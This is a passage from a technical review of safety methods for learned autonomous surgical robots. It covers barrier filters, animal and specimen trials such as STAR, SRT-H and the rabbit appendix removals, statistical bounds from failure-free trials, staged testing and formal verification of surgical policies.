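A real filter would enforce several limits at once, and they can conflict. Suppose the tip is midway between two arteries, 8.2 mm from the centre of each. Without model error, it can satisfy both barrier conditions by standing still. With the 2 mm/s error bound, each condition requires the tip to move away from its artery at about 1 mm/s, and the two directions are opposite. No velocity satisfies both, so the quadratic program has no solution.

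The filter then needs a rule for what to give up. Guler and colleagues note that when a task is impossible at the chosen margin, solvers with hard distance limits have to relax a limit or depart substantially from the operator's command. In surgery, it would be sensible to relax the limit that keeps the instrument in the camera's view before the one that keeps it away from an artery. A surgeon would have to set that order in advance, because a solver that relaxes all limits equally may risk injuring an artery to keep the instrument in view.

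When a surgeon and a robot share an instrument, their commands can also conflict. The average of two safe commands can be unsafe, just as the average of paths on either side of the artery can run into it. Guler and colleagues therefore filter the combined command. Their filter also checks the distance to each obstacle from every segment of the arm, not just the tip.

Ten people tried the system in virtual reality, picking up cubes in a cluttered scene. The version with assistance and the filter had the highest average score on a combined measure of workload and control, but the differences were not statistically significant. Assistance without the filter tended to increase collisions, and adding the filter reduced them.

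### Tissue that moves

Standing still is only a safe fallback if the tissue also stands still. Breathing and the heartbeat move vessels, and a surgeon who pulls on an organ moves everything attached to it. If the artery approaches the tip at speed u, the inward limit becomes

$$w\le\frac{\gamma\,(D^2-8^2)}{2D}-u$$

When the artery approaches at 5 mm/s, a tip 9 mm from its centre has to retreat at 0.3 mm/s, and a tip on the edge of the circle has to retreat at 5 mm/s. A filter that uses the artery's current position but not its speed would let the tip advance at 4.7 mm/s when it is 9 mm from the centre. If the policy kept pushing inward, the tip would settle about 0.9 mm inside the circle. If the artery's position also reached the filter 0.2 seconds late, the tip would end up another millimetre deeper.

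Guler and colleagues' filter ignores obstacle speed. In a test with three cylinders moving at up to 25 mm/s, it averaged 2.1 collisions per run, compared with 1.6 for the penalty method, although its contacts were shorter and shallower. They describe the resulting safe set as conservative, which is true when an obstacle moves away, but ignoring speed makes the filter too permissive when one approaches.

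Tissue can also move abruptly, and a barrier in fixed coordinates then protects the wrong place. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in a simulator to insert a needle, and they manually placed an ellipsoid barrier around the stitch to keep the needle from tearing out of the wound. As a second safeguard, they trained several copies of the policy and measured how much they disagreed. Strong disagreement suggests that the situation is unlike the training data, and the system is designed to then return control to the surgeon.

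When the suturing pad moved before the needle went in, the copies often still agreed, because the training data had included many pad positions, and the policy followed the pad to its new place. When the pad moved after insertion, the disagreement rose sharply and the system flagged it. The system also detected a dropped needle, but only 22 time steps after the drop. In these tests, the team let the policy continue after the warnings to show what it would do.

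The barrier did not run during these tests either. Because of technical limits in the simulator, the team recorded one needle path and computed afterwards how the filter would have corrected it. The corrected path stayed inside the ellipsoid, but nobody has tested the barrier running with a moving pad. If the ellipsoid stayed at the old position after the wound moved, it would work against a policy that had correctly followed the wound, so the barrier has to track the tissue as well as the needle does.

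## What has kept learned surgical robots safe on tissue and in live animals?

A safety filter enforces limits that someone has to supply, and engineers have mostly tested these filters in simulators or on bench models. The robots that have stitched, clipped and cut animal tissue on their own relied on other safeguards, including detailed plans, recordings of how to correct a mistake, conditions on the electric current, and a surgeon ready to take over.

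### Stitching intestine to a plan

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two ends of small intestine together, a procedure called anastomosis. According to HuffPost Greece, its developers at Johns Hopkins University presented a keyhole operation on a live pig in 2022. Lu and colleagues name two STAR results as landmarks. In the first, the robot stitched soft tissue in live animals more consistently than human surgeons. In the second, it operated on pigs by keyhole surgery and could recover from disturbances.

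STAR's endoscope combines three-dimensional imaging with near-infrared fluorescence, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The software finds fluorescent markers on the tissue and plans stitches along its curved surface, rather than learning them from surgeons. A hand-written state machine, a list of stages with rules for moving from one to the next, then guides the robot through the work.

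*SutureBot* (2025) notes that a surgeon supervises the stitching. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that STAR shifts control between surgeon and robot according to how certain the system is. An explicit plan makes supervision easier because a surgeon can check the position of a stitch before the needle goes in.

The drawback is that STAR needed more setup than later robots and adapted poorly to changes in the tissue, according to HuffPost Greece. Axel Krieger, a Johns Hopkins engineer who worked on STAR, compared it to a robot that drives along a carefully mapped route (The Robot Report).

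### Seventeen steps on eight gallbladders

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which also has Krieger as senior author, replaced the hand-written plan with two neural networks trained on recordings. A da Vinci robot carries out the clipping and cutting phase of a gallbladder removal. A person first clears fat and other tissue from the two tubes attached to the gallbladder, normally its duct and its artery. The robot then grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on the left tube, cuts it, and does the same on the right. It returns to a standard position after each clip or cut, for 17 steps in all.

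*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains how the two networks work together:

1. Every three seconds, the first network looks at the five latest endoscope frames and writes an instruction for the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube".
2. It also decides whether something has gone wrong. If so, it writes a correction, such as "move right arm to the right".
3. The second network receives either the step or the correction, along with pictures from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments. It generates about two seconds of movement.

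The first network chose the right step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction out of 18 kinds only 70% of the time. A wrong correction sends the arm in the wrong direction until the next check, so the method works best while the instrument is still clear of the tissue.

The robot learned to correct itself because the team recorded mistakes on purpose. About 5,200 of the 18,000 recordings in *ImitateCholec*, its training set, are recoveries from a bad starting position. People also corrected the robot in spoken words during training, and the team used those corrections as further training data, as Krieger explained in Medical Design Briefs' *Autonomous Surgery*. (The magazine's article calls the new system STAR throughout.)

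The robot then completed all 17 steps on eight pig gallbladders that it had not seen before, without anyone intervening in its movements. ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation with Zero Help from Humans* reports an average of six self-corrections per gallbladder. The project page for *SRT-H* shows some of these corrections. In one, the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once, and the first network sends an instruction to take only one. In another, the applier overshoots the tube and moves back.

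Without these corrections, only about one operation in 400 would have been completed, assuming that mistakes occurred at random and that each of the six would have ended the attempt. But no correction helps once the scissors have closed on the wrong tube, and they can close in less than the three seconds between checks.

The robot still succeeded when the team changed its starting position and added blood-coloured dye, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. Dye changes the appearance of tissue but does not flow from a cut vessel or fill the view. The specimens did not breathe, and they had no blood pressure, so a nicked artery would not have bled. In a small comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved its instruments less, and more smoothly, but took about 41% longer. A person loaded the clips and changed the tools, which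 is normally an assistant's job.

When the magazine asked Krieger about safeguards, he described how the robot detects and corrects a misplaced clip, but he did not mention a no-go zone or a cap on force. The robot's safety on these specimens therefore came mainly from the demonstrations it had copied, including the recoveries, and from careful preparation of the tissue. Eight successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%.

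### From a simulator to a live animal

In *Surgical embodied intelligence for generalized task autonomy in laparoscopic robot-assisted surgery*, Long, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator and ran them in a live animal. Yee and colleagues list the tasks as pulling tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips. An assistant might do any of these for a surgeon.

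Simulators reproduce living tissue poorly, so this result is encouraging for policies trained in them, at least for short tasks. The choice of tasks also reduced the possible harm, because the robot used no electrosurgical current and so could not burn anything. It could still have pulled too hard or clipped the wrong structure.

### Four rabbits

Yee and colleagues let a policy cut living tissue with electric current, which they believe no learned policy had done before. The operation was an appendix removal. The robot had two general-purpose arms, one holding a grasper and the other a dissector. The policy had learned from recordings of a surgeon using hand-held instruments on four other live rabbits. It received the endoscope image and the instruments' positions and issued commands five times a second.

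Before each run, the surgeon placed the instruments and compared their positions with the range in the recordings. During the run, the surgeon pressed a key to indicate to the policy which phase it was in (approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting) and could take back control at any moment.

The team had meant the software to recognise the phase by itself. In earlier tests on a rabbit cadaver, the recognition network typically jumped to the final phase within about 11 seconds. In the live rabbits it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. If the software switches to the cutting phase too early, the robot may try to cut the appendix before lifting it, so the surgeon's keypress also served as a safeguard.

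The engineers also set hard limits:

- **Current.** It flowed only if the policy's request was strong enough, the policy made the request twice in a row, the dissector's jaws were closed, the system was armed and the operator's interlock allowed it.
- **Port.** The arm would stop if the instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point.
- **Joints.** A monitor stopped an arm that came too close to the end of a joint's range.
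- **Speed.** The controller allowed at most 50 mm/s, although the surgeon's recorded movements reached about 110 mm/s.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy removed the appendix | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under the policy's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time with the current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Largest distance between shaft and port | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | Not applicable |
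| Starting readings inside the recorded range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not applicable |
| Alive after seven days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first three rabbits, the policy went from the first approach to the cut in a single run, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments. The joint monitor stopped the fourth run before the policy could move anything. A robot arm can often hold an instrument in the same place with several different sets of joint angles, and the left arm had started in an awkward one. The surgeon completed the operation by hand.

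Yee and colleagues fairly attribute the failure in the fourth rabbit to the controller rather than the policy, so that rabbit provides no evidence about how the policy behaves. The evidence for the policy comes from the other three runs, which total 66 seconds of control and just under 11 seconds of current. All four animals survived, and the team found no gross abnormality during a week of observation. The follow-up matters because some burns appear late.

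The 5 mm limit never had to stop the policy, because every reading above it that day came while a person was controlling the arms remotely. The dissector's jaws were closed whenever the current was on, but the conditions on the current guaranteed this. None of the five conditions tested what was between the jaws, so all of them could still have been met if the policy had gripped a loop of bowel instead of the appendix. Only the surgeon could then have prevented the burn.

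Live-animal trials can also expose faults that have nothing to do with learning. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a gallbladder operation on a live pig in which a veterinarian controlled every movement. The signals reporting the robot's state stalled for 3.7 minutes, and the team had to restart the software. A learned policy relies on the same kind of signal, so it would need a rule to hold still when the signal stops.

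### Closer copying, more violations

Before the live trials, Yee and colleagues compared 31 versions of their policy, with 16 attempts each, in a simulator built from scans of a rabbit cadaver. An attempt counted as a violation if the shaft moved more than 10 mm from the port, which happened when the policy pushed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into the floor.

One comparison helps show whether good imitation makes a robot safe. The policy interprets the endoscope picture with a large vision network that other researchers had trained on general images. The team varied how many of the network's blocks of layers they retrained on the surgical recordings, and measured the copying error, which is the average difference between the policy's movements and the surgeon's on recordings the policy had not seen.

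| Blocks retrained | Copying error | Attempts with a violation | Reached and gripped the tissue without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Some policies broke the port limit in most attempts, even though they had seen only movements that respected it. The surgeons had recorded every demonstration through a port, which physically holds the shaft in place. The versions that copied the surgeon most closely broke the limit most often.

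There are two likely reasons. The copying error is an average over the whole recording, so a few dangerous moments hardly affect it. It also measures the policy only in situations the surgeon reached. When the policy controls the instruments, its small errors lead it into situations no recording covers.

How often the robot replans also matters. The chosen policy plans a short sequence of movements and executes three before planning again. When the team made it replan after every movement, violations rose from 19% to 69% with the same network.

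These rates come from a simulator whose tissue stiffness the team had not matched to the real specimen, and they were pessimistic. On the real robot with a rabbit cadaver, the chosen version ran for about 18 minutes without a violation. The simulator was still useful for ranking the versions. If the team had picked the version with the lowest copying error, it would have taken one of the most dangerous versions into the next stage.

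### What each system relied on

Developers tested two other learned systems on models rather than tissue. One, the knee-surgery robot of Lu and colleagues, blocks a cut until the saw is aligned.

The other is the two-armed robot of Su and colleagues, which checks the stability of its plans. Its policy turns random noise into a sequence of future movements. To check a plan, the robot generates a second sequence from slightly different noise and compares the two step by step. It carries out the plan only up to where the sequences diverge, then looks again and makes a new plan.

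With the check, the robot's success rate rose from 55% to 80% on tissue tasks and from 55% to 60% on needle tasks. Each setting had 20 trials, so chance could explain either gain. The check also detects only indecision, so a policy that heads for the wrong tube every time will generate two matching plans and pass.

| System | Learned from | Tested on | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
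| STAR | Nothing: engineers wrote its planner | Intestine of live pigs | Markers, a stitch plan, fixed stages, a supervising surgeon |
| SRT-H | About 18,000 recordings of people operating the robot | 8 pig gallbladders outside the body | Self-correction, pauses while a person changed tools |
| Long and colleagues | Reinforcement learning in a simulator | Three assistive tasks in a live animal | No electrosurgical current |
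| Yee and colleagues | 849 recordings of a surgeon with hand-held instruments | 4 live rabbits | Surgeon set the phase and could take over; limits on current, port, joints and speed |
| Su and colleagues | 600 recordings of people operating the robot | Soft model | Limits on speed and workspace, check for unstable plans |
| Lu and colleagues | 21 human knee operations | Knee prosthesis | Rule that blocks a cut before alignment |

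None of the six systems is known to have used a safety limit inferred from surgeons' behaviour. The systems that used human recordings learned how to move from them, and engineers wrote the hard limits.

The rabbit trial came closest to using one. The surgeon manually applied a form of the support rule, which keeps a robot close to what experts did, by comparing the starting positions with the range in the recordings. But the check was not binding, since the run went ahead in the second and third rabbits with two of the six readings outside the range. It also applied only to the start of the run.

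### Does copying a careful surgeon make a robot careful?

These results could mean that explicit limits are largely unnecessary, because a surgeon's caution is part of how the surgeon moves, and a robot that copies the movements well also copies the caution.

In the gallbladder recordings, for example, the operators relaxed their pull on the gallbladder's neck each time the clip applier went back for a new clip, to avoid damaging the tissue. A policy that copies these recordings will tend to do the same, although nobody has written down a limit on tension.

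SRT-H succeeded on eight gallbladders of different shapes, from changed starting positions and with dye on the tissue. The rabbit policy completed two operations that began partly outside the range of its recordings. The policies therefore handled some variation, and no run under their control is known to have caused an injury.

However, it matters whose caution the robot copies. Krieger told the magazine that the system learned by watching videos of expert surgeons, but according to *ImitateCholec*, the recordings were made by two research assistants with no clinical role, whom a surgical resident had trained. One of them made 94% of the recordings. They worked on specimens that could not bleed and, to save tissue, mostly used clips that did not lock. The distance they kept from neighbouring structures may be a poor guide to the distance a surgeon would keep in a patient.

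The opposing view is that imitation offers no protection when the anatomy is unfamiliar. A policy learns what to do in the situations in its training data, but it isn't trained to stop in others. SRT-H's training set leaves out the situations where this would matter most, because the team rejected about 10% of the specimens before recording, for reasons such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. If a hospital's patients varied as much as the original specimens, about one in ten would have anatomy that was missing from the robot's training data.

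Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, trained three types of policy to cut a clipped tube, using 700 recordings on an artificial gallbladder. They then tested the policies on unfamiliar anatomy in real pig gallbladders, some of which had the duct and artery swapped or not fully cleared. The policies often misjudged depth or position and sometimes approached the wrong tube. They didn't stop themselves when this happened, and the person running the test ended any trial that seemed likely to damage tissue.

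When the team doubled the bench recordings from 500 to 1,000 for a second task, picking up a needle, success improved slightly on the bench but fell on animal tissue.

More varied recordings did help. Chen and colleagues added 700 clips of real pig tissue and estimated the instruments' movements from the video. This raised the average success rate for cutting by 42 percentage points on normal gallbladders and by 23 on abnormal ones. The policies also approached the wrong tube less often. Imitation therefore gives some protection outside familiar anatomy, but that protection weakens as the anatomy departs from the recordings, and the team acknowledges that success on real tissue is still far from reliable.

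A hazard that appears in no recording is harder to handle. Without a filter, the policy that copied demonstrations in Hu and colleagues' simulator tests entered the no-go zone in most runs, because it had learned one good route and had not learned to leave it.

The successful trials on tissue can't settle the disagreement, because people had dealt with most of the unfamiliar situations before the policy started, by clearing the tubes, positioning the instruments and naming the phase. The one surprise in the rabbit trial, the awkward joint angles, triggered a hand-written limit, and the policy had no part in the response.

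A fairer test would use gallbladders like the abnormal ones in Chen and colleagues' study and run the same policy with and without a separate limit around the structures it must not cut. Surgeons would count the wrong cuts and the times the robot handed over control. If the limit prevented few wrong cuts, imitating surgeons would already account for most of the policy's caution.

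## How can safety be tested before the first patient?

Counting wrong cuts can show which of two versions of a policy is safer, but a hospital also needs to know how often a robot would injure a patient. Serious surgical injuries are rare, so a small trial can miss them. A robot that injured one patient in 20 would have a 66% chance of completing eight operations without an injury.

### What a clean record shows

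If a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive an upper limit for p by finding the rate at which a clean record would have only a small probability α:

$$(1-p_{\max})^n=\alpha\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

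Setting α = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the trials would have had more than a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 (learned policy in live rabbits) | 63% |
| 8 (SRT-H on pig gallbladders) | 31% |
| 10 (SSP's filter on a real robot) | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,301 | 0.23% |
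| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The true rate may be far below the bound. When an event has not occurred in n cases, drug-safety specialists often approximate the 95% upper bound on its rate as 3/n, the "rule of three" that *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. The approximation works well when n is large, but for eight cases it gives 38% instead of 31%.

Small trials can rule out common harms. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at the doses they consider. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, we can be 90% confident that the rate with that treatment is below 31%. But they warn that a small trial without adverse events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless.

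In gallbladder removal, a cut or clipped bile duct is more than a hundred times rarer than that. In *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025) studied 737,908 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Bile duct injuries needed surgical repair within a year in 0.23% of patients after ordinary keyhole surgery and 0.72% after robot-assisted surgery. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* puts the rate of major injuries at 0.1% in planned keyhole operations and 0.3% in emergencies.

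The threefold difference in the Medicare data appeared in low-, medium- and high-risk patients. Mullens and colleagues suggest that it may be partly because some surgeons were still learning to use the robot. The choice of comparison therefore changes how much testing an autonomous robot needs. Its developers would need 415 operations without an injury to show a rate below 0.72%, and 1,301 to show a rate below 0.23%.

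Such a test would also reject many safe robots. A robot as safe as the keyhole surgeons would cause about three injuries in 1,301 operations, with only a 5% chance of causing none. Even a robot ten times safer would fail one test in four. Developers could allow one injury, but they would then need about 2,060 operations to reach the same conclusion.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent. If a robot makes 100 attempts without a failure on each of eight specimens, treating all 800 trials as independent gives a bound of 0.37% on the failure rate. But if failures depend mainly on the specimen's anatomy, the robot has faced only eight different situations, and the bound is close to 31%. The bound also applies only to cases like those in the trials, so success on specimens with normal anatomy puts no limit on the failure rate with a branching artery.

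Measurements give more information per trial than a count of failures. If the robot's closest approach to the artery's centre averages 12 mm over eight passes, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, an entry into the 8 mm circle looks extremely unlikely. This reasoning works for ordinary variation in the robot's path, but the spread of eight good passes gives no information about whether the robot might mistake the artery for the duct.

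### From the simulator to the operating room

Developers usually test a robot in stages, and each stage adds a source of harm that was missing from the one before.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Behaviour in thousands of situations, including dangerous ones | Any harm that the simulator doesn't reproduce |
| Bench model | Errors of the real arms, cables and cameras | Bleeding and natural variation in anatomy |
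| Animal tissue outside the body | How real tissue responds to gripping, clipping and cutting | Breathing, blood pressure and delayed injuries |
| Live animal | Bleeding, movement and burns that appear days later | Human anatomy and disease |
| Silent running beside a surgeon | How the software interprets real patients | What would happen if the robot acted |
| Supervised first use | Results in patients | How the robot would perform without the supervisor |

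Simulation is the only stage where running thousands of trials is practical, but its failure rates are only as accurate as the simulated tissue. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a simulator that learned from surgical recordings how a scene changes when instruments move. A second network classifies the resulting video as showing success or failure. On stitching tasks with artificial pads, success in the simulator correlated strongly with success on a real da Vinci robot. The evidence for pig gallbladders is preliminary.

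A strong correlation helps a team choose between policies, but it doesn't show that the simulated failure rate is right. Yee and colleagues could rank their policies in a simulator even though it produced far more violations than the real robot did. The correlation also measures common successes and failures rather than rare injuries.

Developers who use physical models and tissue have to keep testing separate from improvement. In *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents revised an endoscope robot's policy using evidence from its failed physical attempts. Successful insertions rose from 2 of 21 in the first version to 17 of 21 in the fourth. A success rate can be too optimistic when it is measured in the same setting used to improve the policy. The team then froze the policy and tested it on six separate pig specimens, where it did better than the other autonomous policies.

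Live animals add bleeding and breathing, but a healthy animal lacks the disease that brings a patient to surgery. About 88% of the Medicare patients had an inflamed gallbladder, which makes the duct and artery harder to tell apart. Ethics and cost also keep animal trials too small to show an injury rate below 1%.

In silent running, the software receives live video and instrument positions during an ordinary operation and computes the robot's next movement, but only the surgeon moves the instruments. Researchers could test the software this way on thousands of patients, including some with rare anatomy, without any risk from the robot's movements. The tests would reveal vessels the software missed or phases of the operation it misidentified, as the recognition network did in the live rabbits.

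Silent running can't show how the robot's own errors would build up, because the surgeon's next movement always returns the instrument to a normal position. It therefore measures much the same thing as the copying error in the rabbit study, which was a poor guide to safety. A difference from the surgeon's movement may also be harmless, so surgeons would have to judge which differences were dangerous.

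The first use in patients would keep a surgeon in charge. Participants at a US workshop thought the most realistic near-term approach was for robots to carry out narrow subtasks under supervision, according to *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026). They expected humans to keep leading complex soft-tissue surgery for the foreseeable future.

The test then also covers the supervising surgeon's attention. *Endoscopic Depth Estimation Based on Deep Learning* (2025) describes the risk that clinicians defer to an algorithm's guidance even when it is subtly wrong. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous error in 1% of operations. If the surgeon catches 95% of these errors, the injury rate is 0.05%. If months of smooth operations make the surgeon less watchful and the share caught falls to 70%, the injury rate rises to 0.3%, which is higher than in ordinary keyhole surgery.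 Early trials with alert experts may therefore underestimate the injury rate in routine use.

### Proving what a policy will do

Trials cover only the situations that occur in them. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to prove a statement about every input in a given range, without running the robot.

Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) applied formal verification to a simulated kidney operation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*. A robot arm had to grasp the fat covering the kidney and lift it to expose a tumour. The policy's inputs were the tip's position, the target's position, the distance between them and whether the gripper was closed. The policy could move the tip 0.5 mm in either direction along each axis or hold it still.

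The team drew a safe workspace that kept the instrument away from the ribs and spine, and wrote 11 limits for its edges. Each limit has the form

$$x_1\in[a_1,b_1],\ \dots,\ x_n\in[a_n,b_n]\ \Rightarrow\ y_{\text{unsafe}}<y_{\text{other}}$$

The x variables are the network's inputs, and the y variables are its scores for the possible actions. The formula requires that, for every input in the ranges, the unsafe action scores lower than another action. A robot that always takes the highest-scoring action will then never choose the unsafe one within those ranges.

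The software checks a safety limit by passing ranges of inputs through the network, layer by layer, to get a range for each action's score. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, the unsafe action scores x and a safe action scores x + 0.5. The safe action always scores higher, but the two ranges, 0 to 1 and 0.5 to 1.5, overlap, so comparing them doesn't prove this. If the software splits the range of x into three equal parts, the highest unsafe score in each part is below the lowest safe one (0.33 against 0.5 in the first part), which proves that the safe action always scores higher. The software keeps splitting until it has proved or disproved the limit in every part.

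The violation rate is the share of the input range where the policy breaks the limit. A policy trained with a penalty for leaving the workspace had an average rate of 3.07%, compared with 27% for one trained without the penalty. Both exposed the tumour about equally well.

The average does not show which limits a policy breaks. The penalty-trained policy met nine of the limits everywhere, but it broke another in 9.4% of the range and the one facing the spine in 24.4%. Training on a few limits also gave little protection against breaking the others. One policy met all of the few limits it was trained on but broke another in 100% of the range.

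Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but this holds only if the robot is no more likely to enter the unsafe part of the range than the rest. If the unsafe part made up 3% of the range but every operation passed through it, every operation would include a violation. The team therefore also recorded 1,000 simulated runs, in which the robot rarely reached the states that the verification had marked as unsafe.

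### Three policies out of 300

Later work by members of the same group used verification to choose a policy. Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, trained policies to steer an endoscope through a simulated colon. The software reduced each camera image to a four-by-four grid of brightness values. Because the colon wall looks bright when the camera's light is close to it, the team wrote four rules that forbid the policy from steering towards one side of the grid when that side is bright and the rest is dark.

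The team checked 300 policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and 300 trained by the Lagrangian method with a limit on wall contact. Both methods produced policies that reached the end of every simulated colon. None of the ordinary policies obeyed all four rules, and only three of the Lagrangian policies did. One of those three also took the shortest route of any method compared in three of the four colons, so obeying the rules did not worsen its performance.

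Choosing a policy by trial runs would have been much less reliable. If all 300 policies failed in 10% of trials, about 105 would get through ten trials without a failure. Verification also finds specific weaknesses. For one ordinary policy, changing the brightness of a single square by 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, switched its action from safe to unsafe.

The four rules cover only about one in 70,000 of the possible camera grids, by volume. "Bright" means a value of at least 0.8 and "dark" at most 0.6, so no rule covers a grid with a square at 0.7. A sharp bend that is bright on two sides at once isn't covered either. Many of the uncovered grids would never occur in a colon, but the proof doesn't apply to those that do.

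### Sampling instead of proving

Exact proofs require much more computation as the number of inputs grows, so the colonoscopy team used 16 brightness values instead of a full image. Statistical model checking replaces the proof with simulations of the policy in randomly sampled scenarios, and stops if it finds a violation. If enough scenarios pass, it establishes with a chosen confidence that the probability of a violation is below a chosen limit.

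Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) used this method in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* for two standard robotics problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a four-rotor drone. Each scenario combined a random starting state with random disturbances. A policy passed a scenario only if it stayed within limits on position, angle and speed for the whole simulated run and earned a minimum reward. The team required 99% confidence that the policy would fail in at most 1% of scenarios, which takes 459 runs without a failure under the zero-failure formula.

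When a policy failed, the team added the scenarios it had failed to its training and tested the retrained policy on new ones. When a policy passed, they enlarged the set of starting states and trained it further. The final regions were 6 times as large as the mathematically certified starting region for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone.

Repeated checking weakens the guarantee. If 50 policies in a row were just over the 1% limit, each would have about a 1% chance of passing by luck, so there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. Engineers can compensate by requiring more clean runs in later rounds.

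Four policies trained by conventional reinforcement learning had reached similar rewards in training but broke the limits in 2.6% to 48% of scenarios, so high average reward again did not predict safety.

The physical tests showed the limits of both mathematical and statistical guarantees. A conventional controller with a mathematical proof of stability failed on the real drone when a fan blew at it, because the proof relied on a simplified model of the drone. The sampled policies withstood the fan. But an early policy, trained without noise, could not keep the real pole upright even though it had passed the statistical check on a smaller region. Its certificate was valid only for scenarios drawn from the simulator.

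| Work | What the check establishes | Inputs it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pore and colleagues | The policy prefers another action to one that breaks a workspace limit | Ranges of tip and target positions | Penalty-trained policy breaks limits in 3.07% of the range on average |
| Corsi and colleagues | The policy doesn't steer towards a bright side | Brightness grids with one bright side | 3 of 300 constrained policies pass |
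| Curcio and colleagues | The simulated run breaks no limit and earns enough reward | Random starts and disturbances | At most 1% violations, with 99% confidence |

A surgical version would need simulated patients, and the result would depend on how the engineers chose them. If one patient in 200 has a rare anatomy, a policy that injures all of those patients and no others has a violation rate of 0.5% and still meets a 1% limit. As with domain randomisation, engineers would need to check each condition separately.

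### When the software has the wrong artery

Pore and colleagues assumed that scans taken before surgery gave the correct positions of the organs and tumour. Their proof covers the step from those positions to the robot's action. If the spine is 5 mm from where the software places it, the policy can obey every verified limit and still hit bone. The colonoscopy rules have the same weakness because they use brightness to estimate distance. Blood can make a nearby wall look dark, and reflections from fluid can make a distant one look bright. Corsi and colleagues list lighting, fluids and polyps as topics for future work.

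Errors in identifying anatomy can cause more injuries than a safety proof prevents. If the software mistakes the bile duct for the gallbladder's duct in 0.5% of patients and nobody notices, the robot will cut the wrong duct in those patients, even if it is proven to always cut the duct it selected. An error rate of 0.5% would be twice the rate of serious bile duct injury in the Medicare data for keyhole surgery. Developers therefore have to measure identification errors separately, on patients whose anatomy surgeons have confirmed.

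### How to catch a wrong limit

A limit inferred from demonstrations needs its own test. The usual test in machine learning is to check the model's predictions on data held back from training. With safe recordings, this can reveal only limits that are too strict. In the artery example, a keep-out radius of 12 mm would fail because it forbids a held-back path that passes 11 mm from the artery, but any radius up to 11 mm would pass, and so would no limit at all.

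Surgeons can mark danger zones on video or scans, and engineers can then check whether the learned limit forbids those zones. The video and scans should come from patients who are not in the training data, because neighbouring frames from one operation are nearly identical. The marked zones should include dangers that no surgeon approached in the training data, such as a second artery behind the gallbladder, since the algorithm is most likely to miss those.

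The score for a learned safety limit has to reflect how a robot would use it. The largest gap between the learned and true boundaries, in millimetres, is more informative than the area the two zones share. If the true danger zone has a radius of 8 mm and the learned one 7.5 mm, the learned zone covers 88% of the true one, but a robot that prefers short paths will follow the learned edge, half a millimetre inside the true zone, in every operation. Surgeons also disagree about where danger begins, so several should mark each case.

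Engineers could also look for gaps in the learned limit by having the robot plan routes on many patients' scans without moving. A planner that looks for the shortest route will use any gap that shortens its path, and surgeons could then mark the routes they would refuse. One refusal is enough to show that the limit is wrong for that patient. If surgeons accepted all 300 routes planned for 300 different patients, the 95% upper bound on the share of unacceptable routes would be about 1%.

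Engineers can test a learned safety limit on a bench model by having an operator move the instrument slightly inside and slightly outside it. Surgeons who don't know where the limit lies judge each pass, and if they call a permitted pass dangerous, the limit is too loose. For heat, engineers could rely less on opinion by putting a temperature sensor in the artificial vessel. Neither method would show how a diseased human artery responds.

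Engineers can test what the algorithm learned by deliberately changing the scene. If they move the model's artery by 5 mm and the forbidden zone stays where it was, the algorithm has learned a position in the image instead of a distance from the vessel. They can also swap the duct and artery, cover part of the vessel or change the lighting, and search for the smallest change that turns a forbidden movement into a permitted one. The single brightness value in the colonoscopy study is an example of such a change.

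### Approval for a system that keeps changing

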